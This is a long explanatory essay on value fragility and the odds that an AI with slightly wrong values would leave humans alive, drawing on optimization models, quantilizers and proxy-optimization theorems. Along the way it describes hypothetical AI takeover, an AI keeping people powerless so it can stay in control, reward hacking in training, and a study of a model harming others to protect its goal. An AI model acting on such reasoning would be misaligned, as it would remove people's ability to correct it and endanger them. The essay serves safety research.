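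If minds don't converge on the same values and value is also fragile, then even without AI, your neighbor's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you. Carlsmith doubts that things are this bad. He guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values, and when he imagines the futures that various humans would choose on reflection, he wouldn't be surprised if they were pretty great.

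An optimist about AI therefore has two possible arguments. The AI's values might move toward ours as it reflects, or they might stay different without ruining the future. The first helps only if people are still alive when the AI finishes reflecting.

Carlsmith also gives some exceptions to value fragility. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be perfectly happy with a universe full of them, although a paperclip maximizer would hate a universe that contained only one. Similarly, people whose main moral concern is to prevent suffering may not much mind a lifeless universe of paperclips. So by some people's standards, a future can keep most of its value even if no humans survive.

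Carlsmith also applies the argument to humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think alike, but with unlimited power, one would fill the universe with bliss and the other would be content to leave it empty. If small differences in values always led to disaster, most humans would be paperclip maximizers from each other's perspective. Carlsmith thinks that many humans with unlimited power would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, partly because they wouldn't kill everyone. This is some evidence that humanity can survive when those in power have really different values. But those humans mostly share a horror of mass killing, and an AI might not.

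### Why the argument needs strong optimization

The paperclip example makes value fragility look more obvious than it is. Even a paperclip maximizer that optimizes fairly weakly makes almost nothing that people care about, because paperclips are very different from human values. As a fairer test, Carlsmith suggests an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, which is roughly what some developers aim for, but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. He finds it much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before it did something terrible.

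For example, suppose an AI's concept of harm covers injury and distress but leaves out the loss of choices. It would refuse to help make poison and agree to help bake a cake, and in nearly all ordinary conversations it would behave as a harmless AI should. But if it controlled the world and searched every possible way of organizing society for the one with the least harm, it might confine everyone to safe and pleasant rooms, where they would all survive. If its concept of harm left out painless death instead, it might choose a world with no people.

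The takeover differs from the conversation because the AI has a wider range of options. Among familiar options, the ones that score well on the AI's concept of harm also score well on ours, because both concepts developed to fit the same everyday cases. A wider search reaches options where a good score on one no longer goes with a good score on the other. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith explains that people draw a pessimistic conclusion from this. If the search is large enough, they conclude, a future's having the highest possible score on the wrong values is no evidence of its true value, so we should expect that future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. This is called *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law.

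He doesn't consider the argument airtight, because nobody has said in enough detail when the two scores diverge. But it explains why he thinks fairly extreme optimization is important. Without such optimization, an AI with slightly wrong values mostly picks from options where the error makes little difference.

A powerful AI also might not maximize everything it cares about. Carlsmith compares an AI that values honesty with one that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. An AI that used schmonesty as this kind of filter would need it to match honesty only in the cases that actually came up. Similarly, a program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can sort unfamiliar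 photographs quite well, even if the image it would score as most catlike looks nothing like a cat.

### The 60–40 gamble

The case that survival is sturdier than flourishing starts from how easily a good future can go wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill call their view that flourishing is a narrow target "no easy eutopia", and they measure value with gambles. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 100. A future is worth 40 if it is exactly as good as a 40 percent chance of the best future and a 60 percent chance of extinction. Now suppose that common-sense utopia, their world of a hundred billion happy and free people, is worth 40. A gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction is worth

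0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

so we should prefer the gamble to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this kind of conclusion, though they say their view isn't intuitively obvious. Many readers would never accept a 40 percent chance that everyone dies in order to improve on a world like that. For those readers, common-sense utopia is worth more than 60, and it lies well inside the acceptable region.

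Moorhouse and MacAskill rate it so low for moral reasons. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even on some views that cap value, a civilization spread across the reachable universe would lose most of its value if a single star system's worth of it were bad. These arguments are about what is *best*, and people can reject all of them and still prefer living to dying.

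### Survival as a pass mark

The idea that value is a product of many factors explains how a future can lose nearly all its value without losing its people. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate it with a simple model, which works out as follows for five factors. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is all five multiplied together:

V = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ · x₄ · x₅

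The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than 999 out of 1,000 others is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5 percent of futures are worth at least half that much.

Survival works more like a threshold. Suppose people survive as long as none of the same five factors falls below 0.05. The chance of this is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, even though half of all futures in this model are worth less than 0.01. If every factor is mediocre, people survive but the future loses almost all its value.

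The present world fits this pattern. Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral views on which it is already a catastrophe. For opponents of abortion, the catastrophe is more than 70 million abortions a year; for people who care equally about everyone on Earth, it is millions of children dying of preventable diseases; and for people who care about animal welfare, it is billions of farmed animals living in misery. Whichever of these views is right, the world has lost a great deal of value, yet about eight billion people are alive. But people run the present world, and every ruler so far has needed other people.

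As in the exam, people can survive small errors on every factor but not a large error on even one. The chance of survival also depends on the pass mark, and would fall from 77 percent to about 17 percent if people needed at least 0.3 on every factor.

Published estimates of "survival" may not measure whether humans stay alive. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives illustrative figures close to his own views: a better than 80 percent chance that we survive this century, and a future less than 10 percent as good as it could be if we do. He counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, so the remaining probability would include a world where a misaligned AI keeps healthy humans as pets. At exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Perfecting the futures where we survive would add 0.8 × 0.9, or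 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

### What counts as a living human?

A pass mark is only useful if we can tell what passes, and both "human" and "alive" have difficult edges.

A freezer could hold thousands of human embryos for a long time with very few resources. People who believe a human life begins at conception might say the freezer contains living humans, but hardly anyone would say that humanity had survived if the freezer was all that remained.

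An AI might scan everyone's brain without asking, destroying the brains in the process, and run the copies on a computer. In 2020, 54 percent of the philosophers who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation thought the person would die or leaned that way, and 28 percent thought the person would survive. This AI would have killed everyone on the majority view, though it may have made them immortal on the minority view.

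An AI could leave people's bodies intact but remove their ambition, curiosity and anger, so that they needed less space and caused less trouble. Changing one preference doesn't kill a person, but replacing all of their memories and preferences might, and there is no obvious point in between where the person stops existing.

A single survivor is enough to make "living humans continue to exist" true. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction so that it doesn't occur if a morally valuable successor replaces humanity. By their definition, an AI that killed all eight billion people and replaced them with wiser and happier beings would not have caused extinction.

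These cases would matter little if futures came about at random, because very few random futures consist of a freezer full of embryos. They matter more if an AI selects the future by optimizing. Suppose an AI is trying to get as many resources as possible for some other project, and its values require only that living humans exist. It will look for the future that meets this requirement with the fewest resources. That future lies at the edge of its definition of "living humans", where the definition is most likely to be wrong. People survive in a mediocre world because it usually provides more than survival requires, and this AI has a reason to take the excess for its project.

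An AI trained on human writing should know that a freezer isn't what people mean by survival. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because current AIs learn human concepts early in their training, which makes their motives more likely to use those concepts. Katja Grace makes a related argument about computer-generated faces, which look right although nobody wrote down what makes a face. But as Carlsmith also says, knowing a concept doesn't guarantee caring about it, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislators intended and still use the loophole.

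### From alive to self-governing

Even if everyone agreed on who counts as a living human, they would still disagree on which lives are acceptable. Four common standards get stricter in turn, provided that each includes the ones before it.

| Standard | What it requires | A future that meets it and goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Conscious humans exist | An AI keeps people sick and frightened so that it can study them |
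| Unharmed | The AI injures nobody, makes nobody miserable and alters no minds without consent | A comfortable zoo |
| Free | People choose where to live, what to do and whom to see | Pleasant cities whose laws come from an AI that nobody can overrule |
| Self-governing | People make the big decisions, including whether to keep the AI | A peaceful democracy that never gets around to most of what it could achieve |

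Each stricter standard can only shrink the acceptable region, but we can't work out by logic alone how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are alive in 60 percent of the futures where an AI's values are slightly off. If they are unharmed in half of those futures, free in half of the remainder and self-governing in a fifth of what is left after that, the acceptable share falls from 60 percent to 30, 15 and then 3 percent. People who agree on all the facts could therefore call near misses either mostly acceptable or almost always disastrous, depending on which standard they use.

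The region shrinks much less if the failures tend to occur together. An AI that respects people enough not to harm them may also leave them free and let them govern themselves, which would make the four shares similar. The share that meets the last standard, self-government, may still be noticeably smaller, because people who govern themselves could switch the AI off or build a rival. An AI that wants to stay in power might therefore keep people alive, and even happy, without letting them make the big decisions.

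Self-government can also conflict with flourishing. Yudkowsky describes one approach to alignment as building a "Sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that it could safely run the future without accepting human correction. Carlsmith counts a takeover by such an AI as rogue behavior, and he doubts that even a perfectly benevolent AI dictator would clearly be ideal. Someone who insists on self-government would have to reject that future even if people flourished in it, so their acceptable region excludes part of the flourishing region as well as a large part of the survival region.

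Some people's standards are stricter than any in the table. *Varieties of Doom* lists merely failing to reach an immortal, abundant utopia as a kind of doom. At the other end, estimates of deaths from an AI takeover, such as Ryan Greenblatt's, could be low even if billions of people end up living in the zoo.

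## Random sampling compared with optimization

The main reply to the optimist is that the size of the survival region has little to do with how likely an AI is to meet a given standard of acceptability, because a capable AI steers toward the outcome it most prefers. A simple model shows how much size matters when an AI chooses the outcome.

### The Boltzmann optimizer

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, treat optimization as a gradual shift of probability toward outcomes the AI prefers. One of their examples is the Boltzmann optimizer, which brings about outcome x with probability

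P(x) = p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y) · e^(k·g(y))

The sum in the denominator runs over every outcome y and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The other symbols mean the following:

- p(x) is the probability of x before the AI does anything. It plays the part of the measure.
- g(x) is the score that the AI's values give to x.
- k is the optimization pressure, which can be zero or any positive number.

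At k = 0, the AI has no effect and the probabilities stay at p. Cross and colleagues illustrate higher values of k with four outcomes, A to D, of which D has the highest score. At k = 1, C and D become more likely and A and B less likely. By k = 10, D has become much more likely than all the rest.

Now suppose there are a million outcomes in which people survive, which the AI scores at 0.9, and one lethal outcome, which it scores at 1.0. All are equally likely at first, so the chance that everyone dies starts at about one in a million. The odds of death against survival are

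e^(0.1k) / 1,000,000

The chance of death is about 1 in 6,700 at k = 50, 2.2 percent at k = 100, 50 percent near k = 138, and 99.8 percent at k = 200.

With N survival outcomes and a gap of 0.1 between the scores, the odds are even when

k = ln(N) / 0.1

If the survival region were a billion times larger, N would be 10^15 and the even point would move only to about k = 345. Enlarging the region delays the loss logarithmically, since each tenfold increase raises the even point by 23. Narrowing the gap between the scores helps much more. If the AI scored the original million survival outcomes at 0.99, the even point would be near k = 1,382.

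Ordinary people can pick one outcome out of 10^15. They do it whenever they type an 11-letter word, since there are about 3.7 × 10^15 strings of 11 letters, and they hardly notice how many of those strings are wrong.

The optimist can reply that the delay is temporary only if k keeps rising. If something held k at 200, the larger region would cut the chance of death from 99.8 percent to about 1 in 2 million. So the size of the region matters a great deal if an AI's optimization pressure is limited, but hardly at all if that pressure grows without limit.

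The logarithm also makes the choice of measure matter less than it did for counting. If two people's estimates of N differ by a factor of a billion, their estimates of the even point will differ by only 207. They still have to agree that the lethal outcome is possible, since no amount of pressure can raise a probability of zero.

### The same formula in AI training

The Boltzmann formula also describes the ideal result of a standard way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a second model to write answers that the first one scores highly. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model that only maximizes this score may exploit the scorer's mistakes. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model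 before this stage of training.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives the optimal solution to this training problem, which has the Boltzmann form. Here p comes from the reference model, g comes from the learned score, and a weaker penalty means a higher k. With no penalty, the solution simply maximizes the learned score over the answers the reference model could have given.

Developers can also raise k without meaning to. Some train in several rounds and make the latest model the new reference each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, the values of k add up across rounds, so two rounds at k = 100 are equivalent to one at k = 200. In the worked example, this would raise the chance of death from 2.2 percent to 99.8 percent. Real training doesn't follow the theory exactly, though. In the paper's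 experiments, resetting the reference gave answers of significantly higher true quality than weakening the penalty did.

### When people are part of the best outcome

As k rises, the model puts more probability on the outcomes the AI scores highest, whether or not people are alive in them. Suppose there are now a million lethal outcomes scored at 0.9 and a single survival outcome scored at 1.0. The chance of survival is about one in a million at k = 0 and 99.8 percent at k = 200. Even a tiny survival region can therefore make survival likely under strong optimization, if the AI's highest-scored outcome lies inside it.

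If the AI is indifferent to whether humans survive, the relative sizes of the survival and lethal regions determine the chance of survival, however strongly it optimizes. For example, if three survival outcomes and one lethal outcome tie for the top score, the chance of survival approaches 75 percent as k rises.

Optimists can defend the argument from size fairly well, because strong optimization alone doesn't refute it. Suppose an AI's scores for outcomes have nothing to do with whether people live, so that each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite. If 50 outcomes out of a million are lethal, the chance that the favorite is lethal is only 0.005 percent, and a maximizer would almost certainly spare everyone.

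But the argument fails if people cost the AI even a modest part of its score. Let the scores of the 50 lethal outcomes fall at random between 0 and 1, and those of the survival outcomes between 0 and 0.9. The chance that at least one lethal outcome scores above 0.9 is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

so the favorite is now almost certainly lethal, although 99.995 percent of outcomes include people. The pessimist doesn't have to show that the AI hates anyone. It is enough that leaving people out tends to free something the AI can use, and that the AI acts on the difference.

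### Are humans ever the most efficient solution?

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could almost always get what it wants more efficiently without humans. They are responding to the hope that an AI will keep humans around for something we provide. For example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because we are good at simplifying things. The AI company xAI has planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, reasoning that humans generate truths and inspire curiosity.

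They apply this reasoning to a hypothetical AI that values symmetry. Humans have two matching sides and make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. But the AI could arrange the atoms in a human body more symmetrically, and it could build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently than our civilization does.

Even if the AI had a strange notion of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, that wouldn't protect the people alive now. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies wherever they took up the least space. Humans similarly keep chickens because they have no cheaper way to make eggs, but often keep them in miserable conditions. Farmers have also bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from the desire for cheap eggs.

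This argument is strong against the hope that a pleasant-sounding goal will protect us as a side effect. People would survive as a means to something else only if they were the best means the AI could reach. In the model, the AI rejects even an option that scores 0.9 if another scores 1.0. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for an AI that specifically cares about our welfare, so the argument doesn't cover an AI that has learned some concern for people from its training.

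The argument also assumes that the AI can build the better alternative. Chickens still exist because nobody can make eggs more cheaply without them. Similarly, an AI that couldn't yet run its own power plants would need people, but this would protect them only until it found a replacement.

### An AI that has had enough

The argument also seems to assume that the AI single-mindedly maximizes, since an AI that wanted only a modest amount of symmetry might stop before it affected humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can the AI be satisfied* that an AI needn't have only one goal to be dangerous. People want a limited amount of oxygen, but most would go on improving the world for as long as it was easy, so their preferences taken together are never satisfied. An AI could likewise have many modest wants and one unlimited want, for which it would use all the remaining resources.

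They think even a very simple goal could be unlimited in practice. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could spend ever more energy making sure it was red and defending it from anyone who might repaint it.

In the model, an AI with modest wants still scores higher in the lethal outcome than in the survival outcomes, but by less. If it gets 99 percent of its possible score from the output of one nuclear power plant, and needs everyone else's resources only for the last 1 percent, the survival outcomes score 0.99 and the lethal outcome scores 1. A maximizer still chooses the lethal outcome. A weaker optimizer needs ten times as much optimization pressure to choose it as it would if the gap were 0.1. The argument therefore doesn't require an AI with a single goal, but it does assume that the AI will act on a very small advantage despite enormous harm to everyone else. Many people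 would like a slightly bigger garden but would never consider killing their neighbors to get one. An AI might have similar scruples, though something would have to produce them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give reasons to fear an AI that can be fully satisfied. It might see humans as a threat, especially if we could build a rival superintelligence. Even if it wanted only a few solar systems, it might start by extracting the Earth's resources, because it begins there, and leave the planet uninhabitable. These reasons don't require the AI to be a maximizer, but they assume it has a large project and no regard for people.

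Some unintended AI preferences are much easier to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports various signs that current models seek reward or something like it, and notes that if an AI wants a high score from a grader, developers can satisfy it with few resources. The essay argues that this is unlikely to work indefinitely, because it offers little protection once AIs with such motives are vastly more powerful than humanity.

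### Quantilizers

Developers could also try to limit the optimization itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's design for a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

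A quantilizer with q = 1 just imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base contains. In between, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base. The quantilizer keeps a share q of the original probability and scales it up to 1, which multiplies each surviving action's probability by 1/q. If a share e of the base is lethal, then

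risk of a lethal action ≤ e / q

Suppose the base contains 100,000 equally likely plans, of which 100 are lethal, so e = 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the best 1,000 plans and picks one at random. In the worst case, all 100 lethal plans are among them and the risk is 10 percent. If lethal plans rank no higher than others on average, only about one of them is kept and the risk stays near 0.1 percent. If a lethal plan ranked first, a maximizer would choose it every time.

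Here the size of the region does matter, because halving the lethal share of the base halves the upper bound on the risk. The measure is also less arbitrary than in the counting arguments, since developers choose the base and can draw samples from it. The argument depends on the share of ordinary human actions that leave humanity alive, which is very large, and doesn't require counting arrangements of atoms.

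The guarantee is weakest where people would most want to use it. At q = 0.001, the limit on risk in this example reaches 100 percent, which gives no assurance. If only one human plan in 100,000 would cure a certain disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about 0.00001 to find such a plan reliably. Keeping the risk below 1 percent then requires that fewer than one plan in 10 million be lethal.

Repeated decisions weaken the quantilizer's guarantee further. If an AI quantilizes three decisions at q = 0.01, a particular sequence of actions can become a million (100³) times as likely as in the base distribution. A harmful project could consist entirely of steps that each look normal. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as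 the problem grows.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests choosing q by measuring how reliable the AI's model of human values is, so that the AI optimizes less where it knows less. One commenter worried that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization, and would find out only afterwards that they had gone too far.

The penalty in language-model training has a similar purpose. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) expresses the penalty's strength in quantiles by scoring each answer by the share of the reference model's answers that it beats. At k = 10, only the top 23 percent of answers become more likely than before. This falls to the top 5 percent at k = 100 and the top 1 percent at k = 1,000. With these scores, no answer can become more than about k times as likely, so a lethal answer that started at one in a million would have only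 a 1 in 5,000 chance at k = 200, compared with 99.8 percent in the earlier example at the same k. The results differ because the best and next-best answers have almost the same quantile score, while their scores in the earlier example were 0.1 apart.

### How quantilizers have done in tests

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an experiment much like the worked example. An agent moved around a grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. An agent using Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions bring the most reward, spent almost all of a million steps on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent collected about as much apparent reward and far more real reward, though its results varied more.

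Carey tested quantilizers on three harder games, with less impressive results. In one, a pinball game, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely, which the designer doesn't want. Agents trained to maximize the stated reward found some trick of this sort in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than they did by the designer's real standard. But an agent that imitated human players did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation only in the third, where the agent controls a hopping robot.

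There is no established method for building a powerful AI as a quantilizer. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train one is an open problem.

### The same values under different rules

Value fragility is how much worse an outcome gets when the values behind it change slightly. It depends on the process that turns values into outcomes as well as on the values themselves, so it makes little sense to ask whether human values are fragile without specifying the process.

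Throughout the table, the AI assigns a value of 0.9 to every survival outcome and 1.0 to the single lethal one. Only the rule for choosing an outcome and the number of survival outcomes change.

| How the outcome is chosen | Chance of death with a million survival outcomes | Chance of death with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 in a million | 1 in 10^15 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
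| Boltzmann, k = 100 | 2.2% | about 1 in 45 billion |
| Boltzmann, k = 200 | 99.8% | about 1 in 2 million |
| Boltzmann, k = 400 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |

Two people could agree on how wrong an AI's values are and still give answers from opposite ends of this table. One might picture a maximizer that takes over the world in a week, while the other pictures many weaker systems working under supervision.

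The society around an AI also affects the outcome. A flawed video recommendation algorithm does less damage if people notice its effects and can change it. If AI gains influence gradually and people can still modify it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. If the AI takes control suddenly, people can't correct it afterward, so its values at that moment matter much more.

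Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, partly because they prove that disastrous proxies exist under many conditions. Their theorems do not show how often training would produce such a proxy.

### Do trained AI systems behave like maximizers?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the language models tested are some way from being maximizers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times to see whether they fail consistently or erratically. They split the errors into *bias*, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and *variance*, where its wrong answers keep changing. We would expect steady pursuit of a wrong goal to produce bias.

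On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the models' behavior became less consistent the longer they reasoned or acted. This held even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but made more erratic errors. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

In another test, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

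Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable goal. In the Boltzmann model, such erratic behavior corresponds roughly to a low k, where a large survival region gives real protection. They argue in part that systems that optimize a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. Like other counting arguments, this doesn't account for selection, since developers deliberately train systems to get things done.

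Their results are also compatible with the pessimist's case. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Averaging many attempts reduced the variance, as theory predicts, and they expect other kinds of error correction to help. They also believe their tasks had well-specified goals, and worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models become more capable.

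Maximizing also requires consistent beliefs, because an AI can't reliably choose the plan with the best expected result if its probabilities contradict each other. If it thinks rain has a 50 percent chance, and that a train will be late 40 percent of the time in rain and 20 percent otherwise, it should put the overall chance of a late train at 30 percent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models and found that this kind of consistency varied by a factor of about 4.5 between them. Some of the inconsistencies persisted and were unrelated to how long a model reasoned.

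*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested whether one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, would do something harmful to preserve its goal or give the goal up. The model first compared goals by importance and harms by severity. A simple sum of the ratings from these comparisons explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important, and less likely to when the harm was more severe.

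So this model doesn't protect its assigned goal regardless of the harm. It could still be maximizing a broader score that trades the goal off against harm. Less reassuringly, when the model had to discover the conflict by reading through a simulated mailbox, it rarely took the harmful action, but mostly because it never reached the point of deciding whether to. A more capable model would reach that point far more often, and would then avoid the harm only if it refused.

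*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of alignment as AI systems become more capable, because a scheming AI would also behave well.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, once argued that developers could stay safe by building superhuman helpers out of language models with only a little extra training, because the models would remain close to simulators of human text, which he considered harmless. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* he writes that he now thinks this was wrong, mainly because he hadn't fully considered that the helpers would have to be useful. A quantilizer with a large q has the same problem, because it stays close to what people would have done anyway. Developers who want more than that have a reason to make q smaller.

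## How wrong an AI's values can be before survival is lost

A strong optimizer spares people if its favorite outcome includes them. Mathematical models give exact answers for how wrong its values must be before its favorite outcome is one that kills people, but these answers depend heavily on what counts as an error. For the same 100 outcomes, an AI might have to misjudge 41 of them under one definition or only one under another.

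### An AI that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gave an early answer, using a model that describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. The AI's proxy objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

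Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

Suppose, with invented starting numbers, that revenue and engagement are each at 1 and variety and well-being are each at 7, for a total of 16. As the AI shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the AI optimizes only revenue and engagement, and it can raise their sum from 10 to about 14.1 by increasing each to 7.07 and cutting variety and well-being to zero. The total for all four attributes is then also about 14.1, which is below the initial 16.

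Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly without lowering its score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise its score, so the optimization could not have converged.

In this model, omitting an attribute is lethal only if that attribute is survival. The number of living people can fall to zero if it is the missing attribute, whereas people may live on without art or privacy.

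The model assumes that the AI keeps optimizing until no improvement is possible, that every attribute uses up resources, and that the AI can cut any attribute without lowering another. The last assumption is doubtful when the attribute is human survival. An AI pursuing ad revenue has a reason to keep some users alive to click on ads, at least until it finds a source of clicks that uses fewer resources. The assumption can also make the model too optimistic. In the model, an AI whose objective included people but not breathable air could remove the air without killing anyone.

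Developers usually leave an attribute out because they can't measure it. It's much easier to count living people than to measure beauty or well-being, so survival is one of the attributes developers are less likely to leave out for that reason. This somewhat supports the optimistic view, although the AI still has to count the right things as living people.

### How bad is the floor?

An attribute can reach its floor without causing disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem, which gives two conditions under which optimizing the proxy drives utility below any chosen level. The first, which mathematicians call compactness, is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or terrible. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor.

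Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. In his example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

An AI that values only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off even though the AI ignores half of what they care about. In that case they lose only 2 units of beauty, because beauty can't fall below zero.

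The compactness condition also excludes anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get, an exclusion Neth considers implausible. A person could reasonably believe that nothing is worse than a given catastrophe and still lose a great deal to a bad proxy.

He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every achievable world where it is at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

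Survival fits this condition well. About eight billion people are alive, and most of them would presumably rank any world without humans below the present one. Someone who would welcome wiser and happier successors to humanity would not, so the argument doesn't hold for them. Neth also points out that these results concern the long run, and they don't show how soon the losses begin.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to prevent the damage. The AI could hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, so that gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. Or people could replace the proxy at regular intervals, which works if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If developers do both, and always have the AI trade what currently matters least for what matters most, the world converges on the best achievable state. Neth objects that people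 would need to measure attributes that they left out because they couldn't measure them. Survival is easy to measure, but people would have to make the correction before they went extinct.

He also criticizes the scope of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, which were built for what he calls subset proxies, those that leave out some of the attributes people care about. A proxy can also include all of these attributes but in the wrong proportions.

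### Values that pass the test

Cross and colleagues study a wider range of errors. In their model, researchers train an AI and make sure that its values are close enough to human values by some fixed standard. They then deploy it, and its optimization pressure k grows without limit. Let f(x) be the score humans give outcome x, and g(x) the score the AI gives it. The AI's values g are *catastrophic* if, for every set of starting probabilities and every kind of optimizer,

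E[f(x)] → min f as k → ∞

In words, the expected human score falls to the lowest possible value. This covers many optimizers, including the Boltzmann optimizer. Values fall into a milder grade, η-catastrophic, if the expected human score ends up no higher than some number η.

The phrase "every kind of optimizer" makes the definition demanding. If several outcomes tie as an AI's favorite, different optimizers might pick different ones, so the AI's values count as catastrophic only if all its favorites are the worst outcomes for humans. Winter Cross's informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, compares this to letting the humans influence which optimizer the AI uses, which ought to favor the humans.

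### One hundred outcomes

The simplest of the three frameworks has a finite number of outcomes. Humans and the AI score each outcome from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of outcomes on which their scores differ.

Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. Humans give a score of 1 to each of the 40 in which people survive and 0 to each of the 60 in which everyone dies. How many outcomes must the AI misjudge before its values are catastrophic?

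The AI must misjudge all 40 survival outcomes. No outcome can score above 1, so any survival outcome that kept its score of 1 would be among the AI's top-ranked outcomes.

Those 40 errors aren't enough, though. The lethal outcomes still score 0, and the AI can't score a survival outcome below 0, so it can only produce a tie. It must also score at least one lethal outcome above 0, which makes 41 errors. That number is enough, because the AI could score the survival outcomes 0.5 and one lethal outcome 1.

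Cross and colleagues prove a general version. If humans use at least three different scores and rate m of N outcomes as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test only if it permits disagreement on a share of at least

(m + 1) / N

The example has only two scores, and in such cases m errors are sometimes enough. If humans had scored the lethal outcomes 0.2, the AI could rank them above all 40 survival outcomes with 40 errors, by scoring each survival outcome 0. But humans scored the lethal outcomes 0, which is the lowest possible score, so it still takes 41 errors.

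Of all these theorems, this one gives the argument from size the most support. Even a test so loose that it let the AI disagree with humans about 40 percent of all outcomes would exclude every catastrophic AI. If people survived in 80 of the 100 outcomes, an AI would have to misjudge 81 to be catastrophic. The protection grows in proportion to the size of the survival region, whereas in the Boltzmann example it grew only with the logarithm of that size.

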